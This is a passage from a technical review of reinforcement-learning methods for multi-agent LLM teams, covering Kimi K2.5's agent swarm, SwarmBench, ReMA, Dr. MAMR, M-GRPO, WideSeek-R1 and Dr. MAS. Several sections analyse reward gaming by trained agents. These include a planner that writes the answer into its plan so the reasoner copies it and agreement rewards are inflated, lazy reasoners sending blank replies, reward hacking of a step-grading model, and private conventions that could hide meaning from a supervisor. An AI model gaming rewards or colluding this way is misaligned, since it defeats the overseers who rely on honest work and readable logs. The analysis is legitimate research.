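The gains in speed are larger. To reach a given score on WideSearch, the single agent needed between 3 and 4.5 times as long as the swarm, and the gap widened as the target rose from 30% to 70%. In the launch post, Moonshot AI describes this as a reduction in critical steps that also shortens real time. Unneeded subagents cannot produce such a saving, so much of the delegation must have actually divided the work, though the result does not show how many of the subagents were needed. Moonshot AI's help page,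 *Agent Swarm*, warns that swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks.

In one published example, a user asked K2.5 to analyse 24 hours of recorded video-game play, in 32 files totalling about 40 gigabytes, and to build a web page from the results. The orchestrator created 32 subagents, one per file. The instruction shown for the first subagent names the file, describes the video and specifies where to save the analysis, in plain English that any competent newcomer could follow.

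The orchestrator then created nine more subagents to cut short clips. For the one subagent shown, the orchestrator had already written the complete command for extracting a ten-second clip, and the subagent only had to run it. One script could have run all nine commands, so the orchestrator could have done nearly all of this work itself. The orchestrator's reasoning also cites an instruction file that told it to use subagents for large videos, so the first round of delegation was partly prompted by those instructions. Since the developer chose this example for display, it cannot establish how common either pattern is.

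### Fitting a worker that does not change

As in the two-word game, a fixed worker rules out mutual drift, but the orchestrator can still learn whatever oddities the worker already has.

Suppose the fixed subagent skips the check 60% of the time when told to "check this briefly", so *q*, the probability that it reads the phrase in the ordinary way, is 0.4. Because *q* is below one half, training pushes the orchestrator to use the phrase when the check should be skipped. The process stops there because the subagent is fixed and *q* stays at 0.4. In joint training, the subagent would adapt to the orchestrator's new usage, *q* would fall, and the reversed meaning would become entrenched.

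Moonshot's orchestrator and subagents come from the same line of models, so they may share such oddities before any training on delegation. A worker from a different model family would therefore be a stronger test than another Kimi checkpoint.

The switch from small to larger subagents offers some protection, because a phrasing that worked only on the small ones would stop earning reward. Training with a varied set of workers, as some other projects have done, offers more. Moonshot does not report how its orchestrator performs with workers from outside the Kimi family, or how it compares with a jointly trained one. M-GRPO and WideSeek-R1, which train both levels, do compare joint training with training only the orchestrator.

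### K2.5 with other companies' models as workers

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark of 400 problems, is the closest available test with unfamiliar workers. It tested ten models as orchestrators, including K2.5, on eight kinds of task. Each orchestrator chose its subagents from the same six models, none made by Moonshot, using short written descriptions. It could not call the task's tools or answer by itself, which rules out serial collapse in Moonshot's sense, though it could still hand everything to one subagent.

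K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other orchestrator, but it did not save the most time. Gao and colleagues measured the two things separately:

parallelism rate = average number of subagents running, over the time when at least one is running

parallelism gain = (total time of all model and tool calls) / (actual time taken)

K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the work matters more than the number of subagents, and that good orchestration avoids unnecessary waiting and repeated work.

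Under these formulas, one orchestrator can have a higher rate than another but a lower gain. Suppose the first runs ten busy subagents for one minute and then works alone for four minutes. Its rate is 10, because the time without subagents does not count, and its gain is (10 + 4) / 5 = 2.8. The second runs four busy subagents for four minutes and works alone for one. Its rate is 4, but its gain is (16 + 1) / 5 = 3.4.

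The gain has a weakness as a test for spurious parallelism, because it counts pointless work as time saved. Thirty subagents repeating the same search in parallel would produce a very high gain. K2.5's results therefore show that a high level of parallelism need not bring a matching speed-up, but they cannot show that the extra subagents did no useful work.

K2.5's accuracy with these workers varied by task. Among the ten orchestrators, it ranked second at finding the causes of software failures and at a treasure hunt in which scouts and carriers explore a hidden map. It ranked ninth on average, and ninth on a set of 50 WideSearch problems, where it scored 12.1 and the best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, scored 38.7. In Moonshot's own tests with Kimi subagents, K2.5's swarm had scored 79.0 on WideSearch by the same kind of measure.

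One would expect that drop if the orchestrator had learned to rely on how models in its own family behave, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion. The workers in SwarmBench were mostly small, inexpensive models, and K2.5 could not run searches itself. Every orchestrator scored far below 79 on these problems. K2.5's strong results on the two other tasks are also evidence against a general inability to instruct unfamiliar models. The missing comparison is K2.5 with Kimi workers in SwarmBench's own setup.

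Gao and colleagues ran a control that Moonshot's comparison lacks, though not with K2.5. They gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent the same average dollar budget as a swarm directed by the same model. The swarm still scored higher on three of four tasks. On writing long surveys, for example, it scored 40.5 and the single agent 31.3. However, the swarm could call on five models besides Haiku, so part of its lead may come from the mix of models rather than from dividing the work.

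### The swarms after K2.5

Moonshot has published much less about how it trained the later swarms. It released K2.6 in April 2026, with up to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task. K2.6 also included a preview feature, Claw Groups, that coordinates agents from different vendors, so how well agents work with unfamiliar partners matters in practice. Zhang treats the K2.6 material as evidence of the deployed system's size, not of how Moonshot trained it.

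Moonshot AI's help page sums up the method as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach". The page covers a product that now runs on a newer model, K3, and does not specify which models Moonshot trained this way. The technical report is the better guide to K2.5 on two points where they differ. The help page defines serial collapse as handing everything to one subagent, while the report uses the term for falling back on a single agent. The page also gives BrowseComp scores of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, far below the report's figures, without naming the model or the conditions.

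Moonshot AI mentions one analysis of gravitational-wave events that used more than 20 subagents at once in its K3 announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), but leaves the training details to a separate technical report. A third-party outline of that report, in Diogenes's *Kimi K3*, lists supervised training, then nine expert models trained separately by reinforcement learning, then a stage that distils the experts into one model. The outline doesn't mention swarm training, but it is too brief to rule it out. None of these accounts establishes whether the subagents stayed fixed when Moonshot trained K2.6 and K3.

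## ReMA: a planner and a reasoner trained on one reward

Kimi K2.5's subagents never learned, so any empty delegation there came from the orchestrator alone. In *ReMA* (Reinforced Meta-thinking Agents; Wan, Li and colleagues, March 2025), both levels learn from whether the final answer is right. A planner decides how to approach a mathematics problem, and a reasoner follows the plan and does the calculation. In November 2025, a second group reported that the reasoner had become a lazy agent, and blamed a detail of the training formula. Their example of a reasoner sending a blank reply is clear enough, but their explanation has a gap.

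### Two versions of the team

Wan and colleagues trained ReMA in two main forms:

| | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | One plan, then one solution | Up to 30 turns, each a planner message and a reply |
| Weights | Two copies of the same model | One model with two system prompts |
| Updates | One agent at a time | Both roles at once |
| Planner's reward | Average correctness of the reasoner's solutions, with a penalty for giving a final answer | 1 if the final answer is right and the planner has marked the problem as finished, otherwise 0 |

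In the single-turn form, the reasoner receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 for a wrong answer not in that format. The planner loses a point if its plan contains an answer in that format, which discourages it from doing the reasoner's job. The description of the multi-turn reward includes no such penalty.

Both agents see the question and start as the same model, so either could solve the problem alone. The reward does not depend on which of them does the work.

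Wan and colleagues also considered in theory how the two agents might adapt badly to each other. If the planner assigned only addition and subtraction, the reasoner would become good at nothing else. The reasoner could also learn to ignore the planner. They argue that updating one agent at a time leads to a pair that neither agent can improve alone. But two agents using the reversed code in the two-word game are also such a pair, so the argument does not rule out private conventions, and the researchers did not test for them.

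### What Wan and colleagues found

The single-turn team had the highest average over seven mathematics benchmarks with all three models:

| Model | Untrained single agent | Trained single agent | Single agent trained to plan first | ReMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.05 | 25.45 | 25.58 | 26.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.89 | 33.32 | 35.55 | 36.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.24 | 50.48 | 50.84 | 53.09 |

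The Qwen result depends on two small competition tests, AIME24 (30 problems) and AMC23 (40 problems). ReMA solved four more problems than the untrained model on each. On the other five benchmarks, it scored about 0.7 points lower on average. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems similar to the training data, ReMA scored 74.4, compared with 75.0 for the untrained model and 77.2 for the trained single agent.

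The multi-turn team's accuracy on its training problems rose from about 55% to 70%, and its average score across the seven benchmarks rose by about five points. These results were very sensitive to the limits on the number of turns and the length of each message. Under some limits, the model ended up repeating itself at length within one turn or giving empty replies after a few turns. Wan and colleagues suggest that a single score at the end of a long exchange gives too little guidance.

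Wan and colleagues also saw roles break down in the single-turn form. In one experiment, the planner could split a problem into parts, rewrite it more simply, or pass it on with an empty plan. When both models had 1 billion parameters, the planner soon chose the empty plan almost every time. The researchers attribute this to a penalty for badly formatted plans, since an empty plan is the easiest to format. The 8-billion-parameter planner learned to match its choice to the difficulty of the problem.

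Another ReMA experiment rewarded the planner when the reasoner's answers agreed with each other, whether or not they were right. If six of ten answers agree, the planner's reward is 0.6. If the planner writes an answer into the plan and the reasoner copies it all ten times, the reward is 1. The trained planner often included the final answer in its plan. The penalty for using the answer format still applied, but it did not cover answers written as ordinary text. This is a collusive shortcut in the sense used here, because the agreement no longer reflects ten separate attempts at the problem.

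The reasoner, which was still rewarded for correct answers, began to check the planner's solution. One stock sentence announcing a step-by-step check appeared 30 times as often as under the normal reward. Wan and colleagues call this a role reversal. The words kept their ordinary meaning, so a supervisor reading the log could see that the agents had switched roles.

### Blocking one agent's messages

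The second group re-examined the multi-turn form to find out how much each agent's messages affected what came next. Their paper, *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

A language model predicts each token by drawing on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked attention to one message throughout the network and compared the predictions for the next message with and without the block. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

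KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P can be the prediction with the message visible and Q the prediction with the message blocked. Suppose the planner is about to write either 1260 or 2520. If it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after reading the reasoner's message, but 0.5 each when the message is blocked, the divergence is about 0.37. If the probabilities are the same in both cases, the divergence is zero and the message had no influence on that prediction.

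The researchers compared their own method, Dr. MAMR ("Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right"), with untrained agents, agents trained with ReMA, and ReMA agents whose prompts discouraged trivial replies.

| Team | Reasoner's influence | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Substantial | 75.0 |
| ReMA | Much lower than the planner's | 74.4 |
| ReMA with a prompt against trivial replies | Closer to the planner's, but lower than before training | 75.6 |
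| Dr. MAMR | Increases during training | 78.4 |

(Dr. MAMR scores 78.6 in the paper's main results.) During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

The reasoner had come to copy or summarise the planner's messages, or to send nothing. In one example, the problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it calculated 7!/2! = 2,520 rather than the correct 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The reasoner sent a blank reply, the planner marked the problem as finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer. Under Dr. MAMR, the planner instead asked the reasoner to count the letters, and the reasoner found both repeats.

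This is degenerate delegation, and the team missed the answer because of it. But the planner contributed by doing the whole calculation before the reasoner had written anything. Similarly, the prompt against trivial replies included instructions for both agents. The reasoner was never to send a blank, and the planner was to leave the final calculation to the reasoner, so either instruction could have narrowed the gap in influence.

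The scores are weaker evidence than the example. The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is three problems out of 500, too few to show that training did harm. These two scores also match Wan and colleagues' figures for an untrained single agent and for *single-turn* ReMA with separate weights. In the paper's other 7-billion-parameter results, all seven untrained scores and four of the seven ReMA scores match theirs too. The researchers probably reused those numbers. If so, the drop is not evidence about blank replies in a multi-turn exchange, because single-turn ReMA has only one reply, which has to contain the answer.

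### The argument from the number of turns

The researchers trace the reasoner's laziness to the way ReMA averages over turns. Leaving out clipping, which limits the size of an update, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, multi-turn training maximises the average over rollouts of

(1/T) Σ_t [ (1/|y_t|) Σ_j r_t A ]

T is the number of turns, |y_t| is the number of tokens in the reply at turn *t*, and *j* runs over those tokens. A is the advantage, and r_t measures how much more or less likely the reply is under the new policy than under the old one. Dividing by T stops rollouts with many turns from dominating the update, but it also makes each turn in a long rollout count for less.

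Suppose two rollouts begin with the same planner message. In one, the reasoner sends a blank and the planner finishes the problem in two turns. In the other, the reasoner does real work and the team finishes in four. If both answers are right, both rollouts have the same positive advantage, say +1. The first reply then receives this much reinforcement, assuming the two replies would otherwise have effects of equal size:

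| Advantage of both rollouts | Blank reply, two turns | Real work, four turns |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| −1 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

With a positive advantage, training reinforces the blank twice as strongly. The paper's theorem generalises this. Let T_S and T_L be the numbers of turns in the short and long rollouts, and let κ be the ratio of the size of the long rollout's contribution to the update to that of the short one's, before dividing by T. If κ is less than T_L/T_S, the short rollout has the larger gradient. In the example, T_L/T_S is 2, so the long rollout's contribution must be at least twice as large to make up for the division.

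The theorem is correct, but it compares only the sizes of the gradients. The paper also claims that when both advantages are negative, the shorter rollout is "penalized less". The second row of the table contradicts this, because training there penalizes the blank reply twice as heavily as the real work.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already described the corresponding effect for tokens. GRPO divides by response length, which favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) and *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describe the same effect. In an experiment in the latter, a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses.

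Whether dividing by T favours blanks overall therefore depends on how often blanks succeed. Suppose blank replies and real work are the only two options, always lasting two and four turns. Let *f* be the share of rollouts with a blank, and let R_blank and R_work be the average rewards. If advantages are measured from the overall average, without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected change in favour of blanks is proportional to

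(R_blank − R_work) × [ (1 − f)/2 + f/4 ]

The term in square brackets is always positive, so dividing by T can change how fast the team moves towards or away from blanks, but not the direction. If blanks and real work succeed equally often, there is no drift on average.

The argument can still hold when a group contains other kinds of rollout. Suppose one blank rollout and one with real work succeed, while two confused rollouts fail after eight turns each. With advantages of +1 for successes and −1 for failures, the blank gains the most, receiving +0.50, while the real work receives +0.25 and each failure −0.125. If the two failures were instead two-turn rollouts with blanks, the three blanks together would receive −0.50.

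It is plausible that failed rollouts are long. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that when a small Qwen model was trained under GRPO's length averaging, its incorrect responses tended to be longer than its correct ones. But that result concerns the length of single responses, not the number of turns in a conversation. For ReMA, the researchers show that rollouts with lazy behaviour had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps. They do not report how often those rollouts succeeded, and the argument depends on that success rate.

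Clipping might also affect response length. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained the same model with GRPO, which clips individual tokens, and with a related method, GSPO, which clips whole responses. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. They explain that clipping removed more failed responses than successful ones, which left less to counteract the preference for short successes. ReMA clips whole turns, so its turns could shorten for the same reason. However, the GSPO runs used a looser upper clipping limit than lower limit, while ReMA's formula uses the same limit in both directions. Neither ReMA paper reports how many failed turns were clipped during training.

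### The remedies

Dr. MAMR makes three changes to ReMA. The first is to drop the division by T, so every turn receives the full advantage. It keeps the division by the number of tokens in each turn, so training can still strongly reinforce each token of a very short reply that happens to succeed.

The second change gives extra credit for influence. A rollout shows only one continuation after each message, and that may not be typical. The researchers therefore group messages from different rollouts that express nearly the same idea, and average their influence on the next message. They call this "Shapley-inspired", after a method that divides credit among team members by averaging what each adds to different combinations of the others. For this purpose they measure influence as a change in log probability:

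influence = ln p(next message, with this one visible) − ln p(next message, with this one hidden)

If hiding a message cuts the probability of the next one from 0.5 to 0.25, the hidden message's influence is about 0.69. The published formula reverses the two terms, which would give −0.69 and reward messages for making the next one less likely. The reversal looks like a printing error.

The third change lets the reasoner discard its earlier replies and start again. To score a restart, the researchers hide those replies and measure how the probability of the final answer changes. The restart gets +1 if a correct answer becomes more probable or a wrong answer less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases. The base model rarely restarted by itself, so they first trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted mistakes followed by a restart.

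Each step's advantage is then the usual advantage plus 0.1 times the influence credit and 0.1 times the restart reward, after rescaling. The researchers trained versions without each change:

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Division by T kept | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence credit | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
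| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |

Every change seems to help, and influence credit helps the most. Some of the differences are small in practice, since 6.7 points on AIME24 is two problems. The table reports only accuracy, so it does not show whether the reasoner became lazier when the researchers restored the division by T. Removing that division gives a four-turn rollout twice the total weight of a two-turn one, so the gain could come from more training on problems that need long exchanges.

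On average across seven benchmarks, Dr. MAMR also beat a single agent trained with GRPO, while ReMA did worse than the single agent:

| Base model | Single agent | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

The comparison is not entirely even, because Dr. MAMR had the extra restart examples. If the 7-billion-parameter ReMA scores came from the earlier paper, those models were also trained on a different set of problems.

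The researchers tried to assign credit more directly by adding a score for each turn from a model trained to grade reasoning steps, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking. As published, their formula adds the score to the probability ratio r_t rather than the advantage, so it is hard to tell what this run tested.

### Whether low influence means laziness

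A message can be useful without changing what comes next. If the reasoner checks a correct calculation and confirms it, the planner continues as it would have anyway, so the measurement gives that check a low score. The same check would have caught the missing E in ELLIPSE. The measurement also covers only the next message, so it leaves out the effect of a result that the planner uses three turns later.

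High influence can also be harmful. A confident wrong answer may completely change the planner's next message, much as agents in the medical-question experiment abandoned correct answers after reading a partner's reasoning. Influence credit would reward the wrong answer, even if the ordinary advantage later penalised the failed rollout. Dr. MAMR trains its agents to have influence, so the rise in the reasoner's influence does not by itself show that the agents cooperate better, and the higher benchmark scores are better evidence of this.

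Blank replies don't have this ambiguity, but the paper gives no count of them. A more informative test would be to replace the trained reasoner's intermediate replies with blanks, or with replies from an untrained reasoner, and see whether accuracy changes. If it stayed the same, the trained reasoner was contributing nothing at those steps.

In one of the paper's preliminary experiments, changing only the reasoner's prompt after ReMA training, so that it could discard earlier work and start again, raised scores by about eight points on AMC23 and OlympiadBench. This suggests that the trained reasoner could still affect the result, so its inactivity looks more like a habit than a lost skill.

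### Reward, weights or formula

As in the earlier GRPO example, a shared reward allows laziness but does not by itself make it spread. Laziness spreads only if lazy rollouts are more successful, or if their successes get more weight than their failures.

ReMA's length limits could also lead training to favour short exchanges, even without the division by T. Wan and colleagues end a multi-turn rollout with a reward of 0 if any message is too long. Suppose each message has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. A two-turn rollout has four messages and stays within the limit 81% of the time, while a four-turn rollout has eight and does so 66% of the time. If rollouts that stay within the limit solve 70% of problems with two turns and 80% with four, the average reward is still higher for two turns, at 0.57 against 0.53. This explanation fits Wan and colleagues' finding that the limits determined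 whether training collapsed, though neither group tested it.

The missing penalty on the planner is another possible cause. Single-turn ReMA penalized the planner for giving an answer in the usual format. Without that penalty, nothing in the reward discourages the planner from doing the calculation itself, as it did with ELLIPSE, which leaves the reasoner little to do.

Sharing weights might contribute too, since every update to the planner also changes the reasoner. But neither shared weights nor the division by T can have caused the empty plans and the role reversal, which appeared in single-turn teams with separate weights, where T is always 1. Wan and colleagues compared shared and separate weights in the multi-turn form on 133 problems. The shared version learned faster, and both versions reached nearly 100% accuracy in training. The researchers did not measure how much each agent contributed.

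The fall in the reasoner's influence could also be an early sign of a more general breakdown. In the re-examination, the 7-billion-parameter ReMA team's reward dropped to zero after 150 steps, and the 3-billion-parameter team collapsed after 20. Laziness alone would not reduce the reward to zero while the planner could still solve problems. To separate these causes, researchers would need to change the weights, the length limits, the planner's penalty and the division by T one at a time, and measure the reasoner's contribution in each run. Neither group reports doing this, or testing a version that normalises each agent's advantages separately, as M-GRPO does.

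## M-GRPO and WideSeek-R1: training orchestrator and subagents together

Moonshot kept Kimi K2.5's subagents fixed because it expected joint training to make credit harder to assign and learning unstable. M-GRPO and WideSeek-R1 train both the orchestrator and the subagents. M-GRPO uses separate models and gives the subagent its own reward, while WideSeek-R1 uses one model for every role and gives all agents the same reward. Both systems beat a single trained agent. Both papers attribute the gains to better cooperation, but much of the evidence would fit equally well if the subagents had only become better at searching.

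### M-GRPO: two models, two rewards

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained a main agent and a subagent to answer questions that need web research. The main agent plans, uses a tool for logic problems, and sends search tasks to the subagent, which can search the web and open pages. Both start from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, but training updates each one's weights separately. Hong and colleagues argue that sharing weights makes it harder for agents with different jobs to specialise.

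The main agent earns 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and 0.9 for a correct one. The subagent earns a separate reward for each task it receives:

R_sub = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × (main agent's answer is correct) + 0.5 × (judge's rating)

The judge is a language model that rates how well the subagent did its task. A badly formatted output earns either agent nothing. If the format is valid and the judge gives 1 for a careful search and 0 for an empty reply, the subagent's reward has four possible values:

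| Subagent's work | Team succeeds | Team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Careful search | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "Nothing found", without looking | 0.5 | 0.1 |

When all four cases are equally common, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.32. The idle subagent in a successful team therefore gets an advantage of −0.16, instead of the +1 it got from a plain shared reward. A subagent that searches carefully in a failed team gets +0.16 instead of −1.

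This works only if the judge recognises an empty reply. Hong and colleagues call the balance between the weights of 0.4 and 0.5 crucial, but they do not report results with other weights. Too much weight on the team's result adds noise, and too much on the judge's rating lets subagents earn reward for work that does not help the team.

### A fixed batch and separate servers

The main agent may call the subagent twice in one rollout and seven times in the next, but training on many GPUs is easier when every batch has the same size. M-GRPO runs eight rollouts per question and takes eight subagent records from each. If a rollout has fewer than eight, the system copies some at random, and if it has more, it drops some at random. (Hong and colleagues do not explain what happens to a rollout with no calls, which has nothing to copy.)

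Each call appears four times on average in a rollout with two calls, and once in a rollout with eight. Every rollout with at least one call therefore has the same total weight in the subagent's training, however often the main agent delegated. The drawback is that a rollout's only call can count as much as all eight calls in another rollout combined.

The system then uses a separate baseline for each agent. It compares each subagent reward with the average of all 64 records, and each main-agent reward with the average of the eight main-agent rewards.

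The two models also run on separate servers. One server updates the main agent and writes its rewards to a shared database. The other reads those rewards, computes the subagent's reward, and updates the subagent. No gradient passes between the models, so training cannot turn the instruction into an internal signal in the way Vezhnevets and colleagues feared. The agents can still adapt to each other, as in the two-word game.

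An earlier version of M-GRPO, which trained on older rollouts and did not match the number of records, had a lower training reward. The older rollouts may explain this, but Hong and colleagues changed both at once.

### How M-GRPO compared with fixed subagents

Training had two stages. The first used easy synthetic questions to teach the answer format, and the second used questions that the untrained team rarely solved. For the comparison, Hong and colleagues froze the subagent only in the second stage, so the "fixed" subagent had already been trained in the first. The comparison therefore measures what further training added.

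They tested the teams every 25 steps on three benchmarks and averaged three test runs each time:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Joint training compared with a fixed subagent |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | Higher throughout |
| XBench-DeepSearch | Research across many topics | Higher throughout |
| WebWalkerQA | Finding information within websites | Higher throughout |

The paper plots its results as curves and gives no table of scores, so it doesn't report the exact size of any of these gains. The caption and the text are also inconsistent about which colour shows the fixed subagent. On the training questions, the jointly trained team earned the highest reward, followed by the team with a fixed subagent and then the single agent. The jointly trained team used 64 GPUs and the single agent used 32, so the comparison between them does not control for computing power.

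### WideSeek-R1: one model and one reward

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a team to fill in large tables, such as a list of New Zealand's national parks with the founding year, area and location of each. A lead agent can create up to ten subagents at a time to search in parallel. Its only tool is the one that creates subagents, so it cannot do the searching itself. Every agent is the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different prompt and different tools.

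The team's reward is

R = cell score + 0.1 (valid format) + 0.05 (someone opened a web page) − length penalty

The cell score, called item F1, combines the share of the answer's cells that are correct with the share of the correct cells that the answer includes. The length penalty is at most 0.1, and an invalid format reduces the whole reward to zero. Every agent in the rollout receives the same advantage for every token it wrote, so a subagent gets no separate reward for a good report. Xu and colleagues chose this scheme partly because they worried that a more complex one would encourage reward hacking. They acknowledge that their scheme cannot distinguish a bad plan from a bad search.

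When the final answer has a valid format, training leaves out any subagent that exceeded its limit on turns or text, so that subagent cannot earn credit for a success that came from others. But a subagent that quickly replies "nothing found" stays within the limits and still shares the reward.

The other safeguard divides each rollout's weight equally among its agents. The lead agent's text gets half the weight if it creates one subagent, and a tenth if it creates nine. Xu and colleagues say this reduces a common failure in which the lead agent keeps creating subagents without improving the answer. Equal weighting stops large teams from dominating the update, but it changes only how strongly training reinforces a decision, much like the division by turns in ReMA. If an extra subagent leaves the score unchanged, the advantage is also unchanged, and nothing discourages the lead agent from creating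 it. The paper doesn't report a run without equal weighting.

### What the trained team did differently

Xu and colleagues measured the team's behaviour before and after training:

| Average per task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents created | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| Turns per subagent | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Searches by the team | 23.3 | 83.9 |
| Pages opened by the team | 11.9 | 74.1 |

The number of subagents doubled, and each one ran about six searches instead of three. The average could hide a few idle subagents, but there is no sign of the general decline in effort that ReMA's reasoner showed. The extra subagents also seem to have been useful. As Xu and colleagues allowed more subagents to work in parallel, the trained team's score kept rising up to ten subagents, while the untrained team's score fell at ten.

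Training also sometimes led the model to settle on a stock reply that it could not solve the problem. The agents trained on an offline copy of Wikipedia, which did not contain enough information for some questions.

On the 200 tasks of WideSearch, the trained team had the best item F1 of the four versions:

| | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.1 | 28.1 | 8.0 |
| Team | 31.2 | 40.0 | 8.8 |

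With the same data and tools, training helped the single agent almost as much as the team. If the team had gained mostly by learning to cooperate, the difference would probably be larger. Better searching could explain most of both gains. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the two may have learned different things. The trained single agent took 7 of a possible 50 turns per task, while the trained team took 91 in total.

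### Trained and untrained models in the same team

Xu and colleagues tested all four combinations of trained and untrained models as lead agent and subagents to see which role mattered more. Using the trained model in either role alone improved item F1 by a similar amount, and using it in both gave the best score. Trained subagents with an untrained lead agent produced more correct rows and more perfect tables than untrained subagents with a trained lead agent.

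Xu and colleagues conclude that joint optimisation is necessary for the best performance, but their experiment cannot show this because they never trained one role alone. The "trained lead agent" came from joint training and, because the roles share weights, had also learned to be a subagent. A lead agent trained with fixed subagents might have done as well.

The trained lead agent improved the results of untrained subagents, which could not have learned any private conventions with it. At least part of what it learned was therefore useful to a partner that understood its words in their ordinary sense.

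The four scores can also show whether the trained roles are worth more together than separately:

extra value of the pair = (both trained) − (lead only) − (subagents only) + (neither)

The score was 40.0 with both roles trained and 31.2 with neither. If training either role alone gave 35.6, the two improvements would add up exactly and the extra value would be zero. If each alone gave 33.0, the extra value would be 5.2. Xu and colleagues describe the further gain from using both as synergy, but using both would beat using one in either case. Even a positive extra value would not prove that the agents had developed private habits, since a good plan helps more when the searchers are good.

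### Why joint GRPO can become unstable

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with GRPO, which compares every agent's reward with the same average. If some agents work mostly in successful rollouts and others mostly in failed ones, that average is a poor baseline for both groups.

Suppose one agent's rewards average 0.9 and another's average 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both act equally often. The common average is 0.5, and the common standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41. Ordinary behaviour then earns these advantages:

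| | Compared with the common average | Compared with the agent's own average |
|---|---|---|
| Agent averaging 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.41 ≈ +0.97 | 0 |
| Agent averaging 0.1 | (0.1 − 0.5) / 0.41 ≈ −0.97 | 0 |

One agent gets nearly a full unit of credit for its usual performance, and the other gets as much blame. These constant offsets cancel out over many samples, because training cannot make everything an agent does more likely at once, but they add noise in any one batch. They also obscure the useful signal. If the stronger agent does one standard deviation better than usual, its advantage rises only from 0.97 to 1.21 when measured against the common average, but from 0 to 1 when measured against its own.

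Agents can have different average rewards even when they share every reward, because some act more often than others. Suppose four of five rollouts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a search agent acts once in one of the successes and three times in the failure. Across the five rollouts, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the agent's action in the successful rollout gets an advantage of +0.5 and each of its actions in the failed one gets −2. If the advantages were instead computed from the rewards of the agent's own four actions, which have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, they would be about +1.7 and −0.6.

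Feng and colleagues prove that a common average multiplies the expected squared size of an agent's update by roughly

(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and μ_k and σ_k are those of agent *k*, counted over its own actions. They leave aside a correction term that they say is usually much smaller. The factor is about 3.1 for the search agent in the last example. Using each agent's own mean and standard deviation, which is agent-wise normalisation, brings it back to 1. In the example with averages of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is already 1. There the common average blurs the signal without making the updates larger.

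### How much agent-wise normalisation helped

Feng and colleagues tested this on a team of three agents. A verifier decides whether the team has enough information, a search agent finds more, and an answer agent writes the reply. The scores are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Search team | Common average | Agent-wise |
|---|---|---|
| 3B model, shared weights | 34.8 | 36.7 |
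| 3B model, separate weights | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| 7B model, shared weights | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| 7B model, separate weights | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 15.2% on search is a relative increase in the mean of these four scores, equal to about 5.3 points. Three-quarters of it comes from the last row, and the other three settings gained between 1 and 2.4 points each. On mathematics, where a solver worked with a verifier, the reported 5.6% gain equals about 3.2 points.

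In the 7B run with separate weights and a common average, the size of the search agent's updates rose above 80 and then stopped being a valid number. The team learned not to call the search agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this degenerate delegation to the oversized updates. The rest of the team may have adapted sensibly to a partner that no longer worked, in which case the cause was a numerical failure rather than a habit the agents developed together.

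They also tested each half of the correction separately in this setting. Using each agent's own mean raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, and using each agent's own standard deviation raised it from 28.0 to 42.9.

M-GRPO already compares each agent with agents of the same type. WideSeek-R1 uses a common average, but its agents share weights, and Feng and colleagues found the smallest differences in that case. However, agent-wise normalisation does not solve the problem of lazy agents. If every agent acts once in every rollout and all share the reward, each agent's average equals the common one, so the method changes nothing. An idle subagent in a successful team would still get +1. Feng and colleagues say that credit assignment between agents remains unsolved.

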